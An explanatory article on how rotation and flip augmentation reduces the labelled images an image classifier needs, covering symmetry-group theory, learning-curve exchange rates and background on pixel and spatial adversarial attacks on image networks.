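# Rotation and flip augmentation with little labelled data, and its effect on adversarial vulnerability

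## What are rotation and flip augmentation, and what is an adversarial attack?

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its examples as well as on the originals. The simplest alterations for images are geometric, such as rotating the picture, mirroring it or shifting it a few pixels sideways. A mirrored photograph of a mushroom still shows a mushroom, so the copy can reuse the original's label. An adversarial attack also alters an image, but the attacker chooses the alteration to make the model give a wrong answer. Published studies disagree on whether training on rotated and mirrored copies makes a network harder or easier to attack.

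### Learning from few labels

An image classifier learns from a labelled training set, a collection of images that each come with the name of the correct class. Training adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers, often millions of them) to reduce a loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The aim is generalisation, meaning correct answers on images outside the training set. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, write the quantity to reduce as the misclassification risk

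$$R(f) = P(f(X) \neq l(X)),$$

the probability that the network f gives a random image X anything other than its true label l(X). In practice researchers estimate this risk from the share of errors on a separate set of test images.

A network overfits when it keeps improving on the training images by using details that do not carry over to new ones. Having few labelled images makes this worse, because they rule out fewer of those details. If all five training photographs of horses happen to include a fence, a fence detector fits the labels as well as a horse detector. Among 5,000 photographs, some will probably show a horse with no fence, which a fence detector would miss.

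Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton gave a rough way to count how much labels constrain a network in their AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). A label that picks one of 1,000 classes supplies about 10 bits of constraint, so their 1.2 million labelled images supplied about 12 million bits. That was too little to prevent considerable overfitting in a network with 60 million parameters. By the same count, 500 labels in a ten-class problem supply fewer than 1,700 bits.

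### The eight versions of a square image

To a computer a greyscale image is a grid of brightness values, and a colour image is three such grids. Take a grid of three rows holding the numbers 1 to 9. A horizontal flip reverses each row, so that 1 2 3 becomes 3 2 1. A clockwise turn of 90 degrees takes the left-hand column, read from bottom to top, and makes it the new top row: 7 4 1. Combining flips and quarter turns in every possible way gives eight grids and no more:

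```
unchanged     90° right     180°          90° left
1 2 3         7 4 1         9 8 7         3 6 9
4 5 6         8 5 2         6 5 4         2 5 8
7 8 9         9 6 3         3 2 1         1 4 7

left-right    upside-down   diagonal \    diagonal /
flip          flip          flip          flip
3 2 1         7 8 9         1 4 7         9 6 3
6 5 4         4 5 6         2 5 8         8 5 2
9 8 7         1 2 3         3 6 9         7 4 1
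```

The eight transformations form a symmetry group: doing one after another always gives a member of the same set, and every member has an inverse that undoes it. Flip the grid left to right and then turn it 90 degrees clockwise, for instance, and the result is the last grid in the block. Mathematicians call this group D4. Two matrices acting on pixel coordinates are enough to generate it, as *Group Averaging for Physics Applications* (2025) sets out, one for the quarter turn and one for the mirror:

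$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad I = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eight members are 1, R, R², R³, I, IR, IR² and IR³. A non-square rectangle has only four of these symmetries, because a quarter turn changes its outline.

An image's orbit is the set of all versions of it that a group produces. The orbit of the number grid has eight members, while that of a centred, evenly coloured disc has one, because every flip and quarter turn leaves the disc unchanged.

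A classifier is invariant under the group if its prediction is the same across the whole orbit. A network is equivariant if its internal features change in a predictable way when the input turns, for example by turning too. The output can also be equivariant if it is a map, such as a class for every pixel. Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, compared a pixel-labelling network's output for a mirrored image with the mirror image of its original output. The two agreed on 91.42% of pixels even though training had included random horizontal flips, which shows that augmentation can encourage this consistency but does not guarantee it.

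### Exact and interpolated rotations

Flips and quarter turns move the values in a grid without changing them, and a further flip or turn restores the original exactly. Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, build all their quarter turns by flipping the grid and swapping its rows with its columns, and note that these operations leave no low-level traces that a network could easily detect. *A Sensor-Adaptive Incremental Learning Framework for Artifact Detection in Satellite Precipitation Data* (2026) also uses only 90-degree steps, because interpolation might have distorted the shapes that distinguish one kind of artefact from another.

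Rotating by other angles requires estimating values between pixels. If the 3 by 3 grid turns clockwise by 30 degrees, the new value in the middle of the right-hand column comes from a point 0.87 of a pixel to the right of the centre and half a pixel above it, which falls between pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, here 2, 3, 5 and 6, and gives about 4.4, a value not in the original grid. This averaging blurs fine detail, an effect that *Beyond Nearest Neighbor Interpolation in Data Augmentation* (2025) treats as low-pass filtering.

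Rotation can also leave gaps at the corners. The new top-right pixel needs values from above the top row, where the image has none, so the software has to fill the gap, either with black or by reflecting the edge of the picture outwards. Reflection often looks more natural, but as *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) points out, padding still adds signal that was never in the image.

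Rotating an image by an arbitrary angle can introduce artifacts that mislead a network. *Centralized Copy-Paste* (2025) used wildfire images in which pure black was strongly associated with the "ash" class, so a network might have mistaken the empty corners of a rotated image for ash. To avoid this, the paper enlarged each image by a factor of 1.66 before rotating it and then cropped the result. Cropping does not remove the faint grid left by JPEG compression, which works in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and this grid rotates with the image. Woehrer (2026), in *Image Rotation Angle Estimation*, trained networks to estimate a photograph's angle of rotation and found that some of them inferred the angle from the tilted grid, regardless of what the photograph showed. Saving each image as a JPEG again after the rotation suppressed this shortcut. An experiment that uses arbitrary angles may therefore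 measure the effects of blur and padding as well as those of orientation.

### Random augmentation during training

Software usually makes the copies during training and then discards them. Each time an image comes up, the program applies a random transformation and gives the network the result with the original label. *pyMEAL* (2025), a toolbox for medical images, uses a typical procedure. It flips the image along the height with probability 0.5, flips it along the width with probability 0.5, then rotates it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees with equal probability. For a square image, the sixteen combinations produce each of the eight transformations in D4 twice, so each version of the image, including the unaltered original, has a one in eight chance of appearing.

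The augmentation probability is the chance that a training image gets a transformation. At 0 the network trains only on originals, and at 1 every image goes through the transformation step. At 0.5, over 100 passes through the training set, the network receives each image unaltered about 50 times and altered about 50 times. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues reviewed earlier work on augmentation and robustness and found that each study had tried only one probability, or one fixed schedule for raising it.

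Written as an objective, augmented training looks for weights θ that minimise the loss L averaged over labelled images (x, y) and over random transformations g:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \, \mathbb{E}_{g} \; L(\theta, g(x), y).$$

The practice was used early on in digit recognition. In 1998 a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) reached a test error of 0.8% after training on 60,000 handwritten digits and 540,000 shifted, scaled, squeezed and sheared copies, against 0.95% without the copies. In *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), Simard, Steinkraus and Platt called getting the largest possible training set the most important practice, and enlarged theirs with distorted data. AlexNet applied the approach to ordinary photographs, without using rotation. Its random crops of 224 by 224 pixels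 from images of 256 by 256, plus their mirror images, multiplied its training set by 2,048, though the copies overlapped heavily. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) credits AlexNet with making geometric augmentation popular.

### Pixel attacks

A pixel attack leaves the picture where it is and changes its numbers slightly. Starting from an image x that the network classifies correctly, the attacker looks for an image x′ that it classifies wrongly, subject to

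$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

The norm on the left measures the size of the change, and the budget ε (epsilon) caps it. A common choice is the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so ε = 8/255 allows each colour value of a pixel to move by up to 8 steps. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. A change of 8 steps is about 3% of the range and hard to see, but the attacker may change every value at once, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them.

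The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an L2 budget, an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. Budgets in the two norms are not interchangeable. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 makes an L2 change of about 1.7, while a common L2 budget for images of that size is 0.5.

The standard way to find a pixel attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its L∞ version as a repeated update:

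$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction and discards the gradient's size, so each value moves by the same step α. The projection Π then keeps each value within ε of its original. The attack usually starts from a random point within this limit and runs for a few to several hundred steps. An older method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

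### Adversarial training

Ordinary training uses clean or augmented images. Adversarial training uses attacked ones, and its objective is a minimisation over a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

The formula resembles the one for augmentation, but it uses the worst pixel change δ within the budget instead of an average over random transformations. Each training step runs PGD against the current network on a batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Because this changes the network, the next batch needs new attacks. With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight forward and backward passes through the network, compared with one in ordinary training.

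Mądry and colleagues trained a network this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes, using an L∞ budget of 8/255 and random crops and flips. Its clean accuracy, the share of unmodified test images it classified correctly, was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture under ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share it still classified correctly under attack, was 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps. Another weakness of adversarial training is robust overfitting, in which robust test accuracy falls late in training while accuracy on the training images still rises.

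### Why a weak attack flatters a network

An image counts towards robust accuracy when the attack on it fails, but an attack can fail because its search was poor. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure. The CIFAR-10 network just described scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty steps.

PGD can fail even with more steps. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace its failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss that it usually maximises. When a network puts almost all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of that loss shrinks towards zero and no longer guides the attack. Multiplying the network's raw scores by a large constant has this effect without changing its predictions, so a network can look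 robust because of the scale of its outputs.

AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with cross-entropy loss and the other with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. The third looks for the smallest change that produces an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four fail. One CIFAR-10 defence had a clean accuracy of 81.30%, which fell to 79.67% under the PGD version with cross-entropy loss and to 40.22% under the full set.

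Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with no random component. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 it was more than ten percentage points lower. For the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, it fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%, so a careful PGD evaluation of an adversarially trained network can come fairly close to AutoAttack's result. AutoAttack is still a popular benchmark, according to *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), although Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack.

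### Spatial attacks

A spatial attack rotates or shifts the image, and the attacker chooses the angle and distance to cause an error. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, describe it with three numbers, an angle θ and shifts δu and δv, which send the pixel at position (u, v) to

$$\begin{pmatrix} u' \\ v' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} u \\ v \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} \delta u \\ \delta v \end{pmatrix}.$$

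The attack could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and, on CIFAR-10, shift it by up to 3 pixels in each direction. Because the attack has so few parameters, an attacker can try a grid of combinations, 775 in this case, using only the network's outputs.

Limits on how much each pixel can change do not cover spatial attacks, which rotate or shift the image. Shifting a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes the values along it by the full 255 steps, about 32 times what ε = 8/255 permits, though a person would hardly notice. Studies of rotation therefore often report spatial accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly after a random rotation or shift within a stated range. This is an easier test than a spatial attack, because a single random draw will often miss the rotation or shift that causes an error.

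## Why do rotated and mirrored copies reduce the number of labels needed?

Rotation and flip augmentation adds the assumption that an image's correct label stays the same when the image is turned or flipped. If that is true, training needs fewer labelled images because the model doesn't have to learn it from them. The copies are not new observations, and they repeat any error in the original label. Statisticians can calculate the reduction in labels exactly for some simple models, but not for deep networks.

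### Averaging over an orbit

*A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation* (Chen, Dobriban and Lee, 2019) begins with a symmetric distribution, in which every image is exactly as likely as its rotated and mirrored versions. Unlike holiday photographs, microscope images of loose cells come close to this, because a slide has no right way up.

Let f be any number computed from an image, such as a network's loss on it. The orbit average of f is its mean over all the versions of the image:

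$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\, f(gx).$$

For D4 this is a mean of eight values. Over the whole distribution, f and its orbit average have the same mean, because all the versions are equally likely. Their variances differ:

$$\mathrm{Var}\, f(X) = \mathrm{Var}\, \bar f(X) + \mathbb{E}_X \mathrm{Var}_g\, f(gX).$$

The last term is the average variance within an orbit. It cannot be negative, so averaging over orbits never raises the variance.

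Suppose there are only four equally likely images: A, its mirror image, B and its mirror image. A network's losses on them are 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.2, which have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.13. Averaging the losses within each mirror pair gives 0.4 for A and 1.0 for B. The mean is unchanged, but the variance falls to 0.09 because averaging removes the 0.04 of variance within the pairs. An estimate of the network's true loss from 69 images, with each loss averaged over the image and its mirror image, is therefore about as precise as one from 100 images without averaging.

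*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) describes this as a form of Rao-Blackwellisation, a standard way to improve an estimate by averaging out variation that carries no information about the answer. Here, that variation is each image's orientation.

The same argument works for a whole fitted model. Fit it once for each transformation of the data, then average the fits. Chen and colleagues prove that the average has the same bias as a single fit, no more variance, and no higher expected loss under any convex loss function. Ordinary augmented training does something slightly different, since it averages the loss over transformations and fits only once. For that procedure they prove a similar result, which holds as the number of labels n grows while the number of parameters stays fixed:

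$$\Sigma_G = \Sigma_0 - V^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Cov}_g \nabla L(\theta_0, gX)\big]\, V^{-1}.$$

Here Σ₀ and Σ_G describe the random error in the fitted parameters without and with augmentation, V is the curvature of the loss, and θ₀ is the best possible parameter setting. Augmentation reduces the error more when the gradient varies more within an orbit, the set of rotated and mirrored copies of an image. Averaging the gradients for an image and its mirror image removes a lot of noise if they point in different directions, but augmentation gains nothing if the model is invariant whatever its weights, because the gradients are then the same.

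### From lower variance to fewer dimensions

Symmetry also reduces how many separate numbers the learner has to estimate. Chen and colleagues take a list of 100 unknown numbers, each measured once with noise of variance 1. Using the raw measurements as estimates gives a total expected squared error of 100. If the true list reads the same backwards, a crude model of the left-right symmetry of a face, each measurement can be averaged with its mirror partner. This leaves only 50 separate numbers to estimate, and the total expected squared error falls to 50. In their simulation, the average error per number fell from about 1 to about one half.

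*Data Augmentation* (Tahmasebi, Weber and Jegelka, 2026) extends this count to regression, where the learner estimates a function from n labelled examples. If the function is a weighted sum of r fixed building blocks, the squared error is of order r/n. The weighted sums that are invariant under the group form a smaller space, of dimension r_inv. Augmenting with the whole group reduces the error to order r_inv/n, as if the problem had r_inv unknowns instead of r.

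### An 8 by 8 image

A linear model of an 8 by 8 greyscale image multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. It has 64 weights, so r = 64. To be invariant to a left-right flip, it must give each pixel the same weight as its mirror partner. The pixels form 32 pairs, so r_inv = 32 and the error halves.

Invariance to all of D4 forces more weights to be equal. In this grid, pixels with the same letter must share a weight:

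```
a b c d d c b a
b e f g g f e b
c f h i i h f c
d g i j j i g d
d g i j j i g d
c f h i i h f c
b e f g g f e b
a b c d d c b a
```

There are ten letters, so r_inv = 10. Burnside's lemma, a counting rule from group theory, gives the same answer without a drawing: the number of pixel orbits equals the average number of pixels that a transformation leaves in place. Doing nothing leaves all 64 in place, and each diagonal flip leaves the 8 pixels on its diagonal. The three turns and the other two flips move every pixel, because the centre of an even-sized grid lies between pixels. The average over the eight transformations is

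$$\frac{64 + 8 + 8}{8} = 10.$$

The error therefore falls from 64/n to 10/n, in units where each dimension contributes 1/n. With 100 labels and augmentation, the error is 0.10, which a learner without augmentation would need 640 labels to match. This gain is 6.4-fold, although augmentation makes the training set eight times larger, because a pixel on a diagonal, such as "a", can occupy only four positions, while "b" can occupy eight. Diagonal pixels make up a smaller share of larger images, so the gain there is closer to eightfold. A 32 by 32 image has 1,024 pixels in 136 orbits, which gives a 7.5-fold gain.

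The calculation covers how many labels are needed to fit the weights, but does not measure how well the fitted model performs. A linear model that is invariant under D4 uses only ten sums of pixel values, which are too few to recognise a horse.

For classification, Tahmasebi and colleagues turn the estimated function into a yes-or-no classifier by taking its sign. The classifier's error rate exceeds the best possible rate by at most the square root of the function's squared error. At a fixed number of labels, a 6.4-fold drop in squared error therefore lowers this bound only about 2.5-fold, but the number of labels needed to reach a given bound still falls 6.4-fold.

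### How many transformations are enough?

D4 has only eight members, but other groups are enormous. Twenty interchangeable points can be listed in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and there are infinitely many angles of rotation. Chen and colleagues had shown that averaging over just a few transformations already lowers the variance, most of all when those transformations give very different results. Tahmasebi and colleagues worked out how many are enough. They draw a random set S of transformations, apply the same set to every training image, and bound the expected squared error by

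$$C\left(\frac{r_{\mathrm{inv}}}{n} + \frac{r}{n\,|S|}\right),$$

where |S| is the number of transformations drawn and C depends on the noise and on how large the target function can get. The term r_inv/n would remain even with the whole group. The other term is the price of using only part of it, and it shrinks as |S| grows. The two are equal when |S| = r/r_inv, and beyond that point more transformations can improve the error by a constant factor at most. The size of the group does not appear in the formula.

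For the 8 by 8 image, r/r_inv is 6.4, so a random subset saves almost nothing over using all eight transformations. Training that picks one of the eight versions of each image with equal probability on every pass soon covers the group anyway, since a given version has about a 0.1% chance of never appearing in 50 passes. The theorem is more useful for rotation by arbitrary angles, where using the whole group is impossible.

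A user may also want to draw one set of transformations and reuse it for many learning problems. The set must then be a little larger, with |S| growing by a factor of about log(min(r, |G|)), where |G| is the size of the group.

Exact invariance requires averaging over many more transformations. Tahmasebi and colleagues prove that if the class of functions is rich enough, only averaging over the whole group guarantees it. In the 8 by 8 image, the eight transformations carry a "b" pixel to eight different places. Averaging a function that reads only that pixel over all eight transformations spreads its weight equally among those places. If one transformation is left out, one "b" position gets no weight, so the result changes when the image turns or flips. The richness condition is necessary because if the model could read only pixels on the two diagonals, the four rotations would carry each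 pixel to every place it can reach, and the flips would add nothing.

A learner can therefore get nearly all of the reduction in average error and still give different answers for some rotated or mirrored copies of the same image. This matters little if images arrive in random orientations, but an attacker who can choose the orientation will look for copies the learner gets wrong.

### What carries over to deep networks

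The result of Tahmasebi and colleagues rests on assumptions that deep networks do not meet. It covers projection estimators, which estimate the coefficient of each building block φ by multiplying its value on each training image by the label y and taking the mean:

$$\text{coefficient of } \phi = \frac{y_1\,\phi(x_1) + y_2\,\phi(x_2) + \dots + y_n\,\phi(x_n)}{n}.$$

These estimators are linear in the data, so fitting one to two equal-sized datasets combined gives the average of the two separate fits. Training on augmented copies is therefore exactly the same as averaging the original fit over the transformations, and the proof depends on this equality. The equality fails for ordinary least squares, the usual way to fit a linear model, because augmentation also changes the estimated correlations between the building blocks. Least squares may also become unstable when there are fewer labels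 than building blocks.

A deep network fits this analysis even less well because it learns its own features during training, so it has no fixed list of building blocks and no r to count. It also usually has far more weights than labels, and what it learns depends on the path that training takes. Tahmasebi and colleagues do cover classes with infinitely many building blocks, but only by cutting the list off at some r and adding the error from the omitted blocks.

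They also assume that the group action preserves the distribution of images, as in the symmetric case above, and their proof assumes that the target function is invariant. The mathematics also fits rotations by arbitrary angles less well, because on a pixel grid they form a group only approximately. Interpolation loses detail, and rotating the image back does not restore it.

Chen and colleagues analyse a somewhat more realistic case, a two-layer network that may have many more weights than labels, with its first layer trained by gradient descent. They bound its error rate by the sum of three terms, which come from incomplete optimisation, limited data and imperfect symmetry. When the symmetry is exact, augmentation cannot increase the limited-data term. This supports the direction of the effect, but comparing upper bounds does not show its size. The figure of 6.4 is therefore not a prediction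 for deep networks, and experiments are needed to measure how many real images augmentation can replace.

### Why small training sets gain most

Real image collections are rarely symmetric. Most photographs of cars show them the right way up, so a learner trained on all eight versions fits a different distribution from the one it will be tested on. Chen and colleagues measure this mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance images would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. The mismatch can introduce bias, in which case augmentation helps only if the reduction in variance outweighs that bias.

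The two scale differently with the number of labels. Variance falls roughly as 1/n, so the saving shrinks as labels accumulate, while the bias stays where it is. Suppose that in the 8 by 8 example an imperfect symmetry adds a squared bias of 0.01. Augmentation wins if

$$\frac{10}{n} + 0.01 < \frac{64}{n},$$

which is true below 5,400 labels and false above. The same slightly wrong assumption is a bargain with 100 labels and a handicap with 100,000.

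### Augmentation as a regulariser

A regulariser is anything in training that discourages a model from fitting its training examples too closely. Augmentation acts as one even when it does not make the model exactly invariant. Tri Dao and colleagues showed this in 2019 for kernel classifiers, which apply a linear rule to a fixed set of features φ(x). Shao, Montasser and Blum (2022), in *A Theory of PAC Learnability under Transformation Invariances*, summarise their result as feature averaging plus a penalty on variance. A second-order expansion of the loss ℓ shows where both come from. If w holds the weights of the linear rule and φ̄(x) is the average of the features over the transformations, then

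$$\mathbb{E}_g\, \ell\big(w^\top \phi(gx)\big) \approx \ell\big(w^\top \bar\phi(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\ell''\big(w^\top \bar\phi(x)\big)\; w^\top \mathrm{Cov}_g[\phi(gx)]\, w.$$

The first term is the loss on the averaged features, and the second penalises weights that make the score change as the image turns. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a score of 3 on an image and 1 on its mirror image. Under the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), the average loss is 0.181. If both scores were 2, it would be 0.127. The penalty term accounts for 0.052 of the 0.054 difference. Training can reduce the loss by bringing the two scores together, so it favours invariance even without an explicit constraint.

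Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, approach regularisation through information theory. They build on an earlier bound on the generalisation gap, the expected difference between a model's loss on new data and its loss on the training set:

$$|\text{gap}| \le \sqrt{\frac{2R^2}{m}\, I(S;W)}.$$

In this formula, S is the training set, m is the number of examples in it, and R limits how widely the loss can vary. I(S;W) is the mutual information between the training set and the learned weights W, which is roughly how much can be learned from the weights about the particular examples. With 100 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, R is at most one half, so the gap is at most 0.2 when the mutual information is 8 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits) and at most 0.1 when it is 2 nats. Augmentation can lower the mutual information because weights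 fitted to many versions of an image retain less information about the exact original.

The bound that Bouyahia and colleagues derive for augmented training has three parts: the distance between the original and augmented distributions, the information that the weights retain about the training set, and the sensitivity of the weights to the particular transformations drawn during training. They control all three with the group diameter, which is the furthest any transformation can move an image in pixel space. When the diameter is small, the transformations change the images little and so regularise little. A large diameter reduces what the weights retain about individual examples but risks more bias and sensitivity. Their experiments use small rotations and shifts of handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

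The diameter is more informative for small rotations than for D4. A quarter turn changes many pixel values by a large amount, so the diameter is large even for microscope images, where the turned picture is just as plausible as the original and the distance between the two distributions would be zero.

Augmentation also affects the course of training. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) measured how much the gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, varied between random batches of images. Without augmentation, this variation was greater at the start of training but soon faded as the network overfitted. With random augmentation, it persisted because the network kept receiving versions of the images it had not seen before.

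Noisy training tends to end in flat minima, where the weights can move some distance without raising the loss much, and many researchers associate flat minima with better generalisation. Geiping and colleagues tested the link by varying the randomness while keeping the type of augmentation the same. Fresh random versions produced the most noise late in training, and four fixed versions of each image, all included in the same batch, produced the least. Noisier training ended in flatter minima. They measured flatness by moving the trained weights in random directions until the loss on the unaugmented images reached 1. The experiment is good evidence that random augmentation changes which solution training finds, but the link between flatness and accuracy is still only a correlation.

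Two other results from the same paper are hard to explain by symmetry alone. On small and medium training sets, networks trained with random flips were more accurate than networks built to be exactly invariant to flips, though the invariant networks caught up as the data grew. In the second experiment, each of ten classes consisted of rotated copies of one photograph. Rotation cannot produce a mirror image, so no class included mirrored pictures. Random flips still improved test accuracy, and random crops improved it much more. Orbit averaging does not explain these gains, because the test did not require invariance to flips or crops.

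### Symmetry that augmentation leaves unused

Augmentation rotates and flips the training images but not the image the learner must classify. Shao and colleagues show that this can make it need more labels than necessary. They assume that rotating or flipping an image doesn't change its label, but not that every orientation is equally common, so their analysis also covers photographs that are nearly always upright.

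Their measure of difficulty is the VC dimension, the largest number of images that a class of rules can label in every possible way. A class with a higher VC dimension needs more labels to pin down the right rule. If some rule in the class fits all the original and transformed images, the number of labels needed for an error rate of ε is roughly as follows, leaving out logarithmic factors:

| Learner | Labels needed | What the dimension counts |
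|---|---|---|
| Plain training, in the worst case | VC / ε | any images |
| Augmentation, at most | VC_ao / ε | images from different orbits |
| Best possible learner | VC_o / ε | images from different orbits, using only rules that are constant on each orbit |

Each dimension in the table is no larger than the one above it, and the last two are equal for a very flexible class. For example, given k upright images and their quarter turns, a class that can label every version separately has a VC dimension of 4k, and its other two dimensions are both k. Augmentation then reduces the number of labels needed to about a quarter, and a cleverer method could improve little on that.

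The gap appears in more restricted classes. Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from −20 to 20 without zero, the transformation is a change of sign, and each rule labels exactly ten of the positive numbers 1 and everything else 0. The data contain only the ten positive numbers that the true rule labels 0. A learner that has seen four of them, with or without their negatives, must still choose a rule that labels ten of the other sixteen positive numbers 1. If it chooses at random, it wrongly labels an average of 3.75 of the ten numbers that occur in the data. A learner that knows a change of sign preserves the labels of numbers in the data needs no labelled examples. Every rule labels −7 as 0, for example, so if 7 can occur in the data, its label must also be 0.

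The best learner in Shao and colleagues' paper makes this kind of inference separately for each test example. They take this as some theoretical support for test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to the inputs it receives after training. Their example proves that augmentation can be wasteful, but it is artificial and does not show that the waste is large for image networks.

Augmentation can reduce accuracy as well as waste labels if none of the rules available to the learner fits the transformed images. Shao and colleagues describe photographs of land birds on land and water birds on water, with a transformation that swaps the backgrounds. A learner that uses only the background can classify the original photographs perfectly after one example. Augmentation adds photographs of each kind of bird on the other background, so neither of the learner's two possible rules fits all the images.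 The best learners for such cases keep track of which images are originals, which ordinary augmentation does not do. A model that can recognise the birds themselves could fit all four combinations, and augmentation would make it rely less on the background.

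## How large is the gain when labels are scarce?

In the linear model of an 8 by 8 image, invariance to a left-right flip halved the number of weights to estimate, so adding mirrored copies helped as much as doubling the labels. Deep networks can gain nearly as much. In 2022 Geiping and colleagues found that random left-right flips improved a network's accuracy on small colour photographs about as much as 88% more real images would have. They started with 48,000 images, so the result may not apply to someone with 50 labelled satellite pictures. For such small sets, the gain depends heavily on whether the network is trained from scratch or has already learned from millions of other images.

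### Counting an augmentation in real images

Geiping and colleagues used CINIC-10, a collection of 32 by 32 photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but with almost four times as many training images. They first trained networks without augmentation on 13 subsets, from 1,000 to 192,000 images, and measured accuracy on 10,000 other images. The network was ResNet-18, a widely used convolutional network with about 11 million weights. A learning curve gives accuracy as a function of the number of training images x, and they fitted theirs with a power law:

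$$f_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) = a x^{-c} + b.$$

They fitted a second curve, f_aug, to networks trained with an augmentation. The value of the augmentation in extra images is then

$$v(x) = f_{\mathrm{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\mathrm{aug}}(x)\big) - x.$$

The gain from augmenting x images is the number of additional images an unaugmented network would need to match the augmented network's accuracy.

An appendix to the paper gives another curve that fits the unaugmented networks well and is easier to work with by hand:

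$$f_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) \approx 0.8666 - \frac{10{,}799}{x + 17{,}236}.$$

At 48,000 images, the curve gives an accuracy of about 70%. If an augmentation raises this to 76.6%, which the curve reaches at about 90,000 images, the augmentation is worth 42,000 extra images. The paper's tables list the ratio of the two image counts instead of the difference. Here the ratio is 1.88, the exchange rate reported for random left-right flips, so by this curve the flips added between six and seven percentage points.

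### What flips are worth

The exchange rate depends on the direction of the flip and on the network. With 48,000 images from CINIC-10, Geiping and colleagues report these rates for random flips with probability 0.5:

| Network | Left-right flips | Upside-down flips |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.88 | 1.25 |
| ResNet-8, a much smaller version | 1.91 | 1.22 |
| VGG-11, an older convolutional design | 1.89 | 1.00 |
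| ConvMixer, a newer design with fewer built-in assumptions about images | 1.41 | 0.48 |

A rate below 1 means the augmentation did harm. ConvMixer trained with upside-down flips on 48,000 images did no better than it would have on 23,000 images without the flips.

The two flips have different effects because of what the photographs show. When Geiping and colleagues replaced every training image with its mirror image, ResNet-18 lost almost nothing (a rate of 0.96). When they replaced every image with an upside-down version, the rate was 0.05, so the network learned about as much from 48,000 upside-down photographs as from 2,400 upright ones. Adding the upside-down versions to the originals still helped, with a rate of 1.30.

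Extra copies soon stop helping. Adding one mirror image of each photograph gave a rate of 1.89. Random flips throughout training produce no further versions, and their rate was about the same. Random crops, which can produce many more versions, had a rate of 2.59, and crops and left-right flips together reached 3.79.

Geiping and colleagues did not test rotation by itself. Their closest test used TrivialAugment, which applies one of 14 colour and geometric changes, including rotation, to each image. Combined with flips and crops, it was worth about 100,000 extra images to a set of 50,000, equivalent to tripling the data, but its value fell quickly as the set grew. Left-right flips were worth less to small sets but kept their value longer, up to about 350,000 images. The 350,000 figure is an extrapolation, because the largest set they trained on had 192,000 images. The TrivialAugment estimate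 is also rough. A separate calculation at 48,000 images, which did not use a fitted curve for the augmented networks, put the same combination at four times the data or more.

### The same exchange rate can add a little accuracy or a lot

An exchange rate of 2 sounds equally good at any size of training set, but its effect on accuracy depends on the slope of the learning curve. The fitted curve above implies the following gains from doubling the data:

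| Images before and after doubling | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 27% | 31% | 3 |
| 12,000 to 24,000 | 50% | 60% | 11 |
| 48,000 to 96,000 | 70% | 77% | 7 |
| 96,000 to 192,000 | 77% | 82% | 4 |

Augmentation helps most when the training set is of intermediate size. A network trained from scratch on 1,000 photographs learns so little that doubling the number of photographs barely helps, and flips cannot do much better than that.

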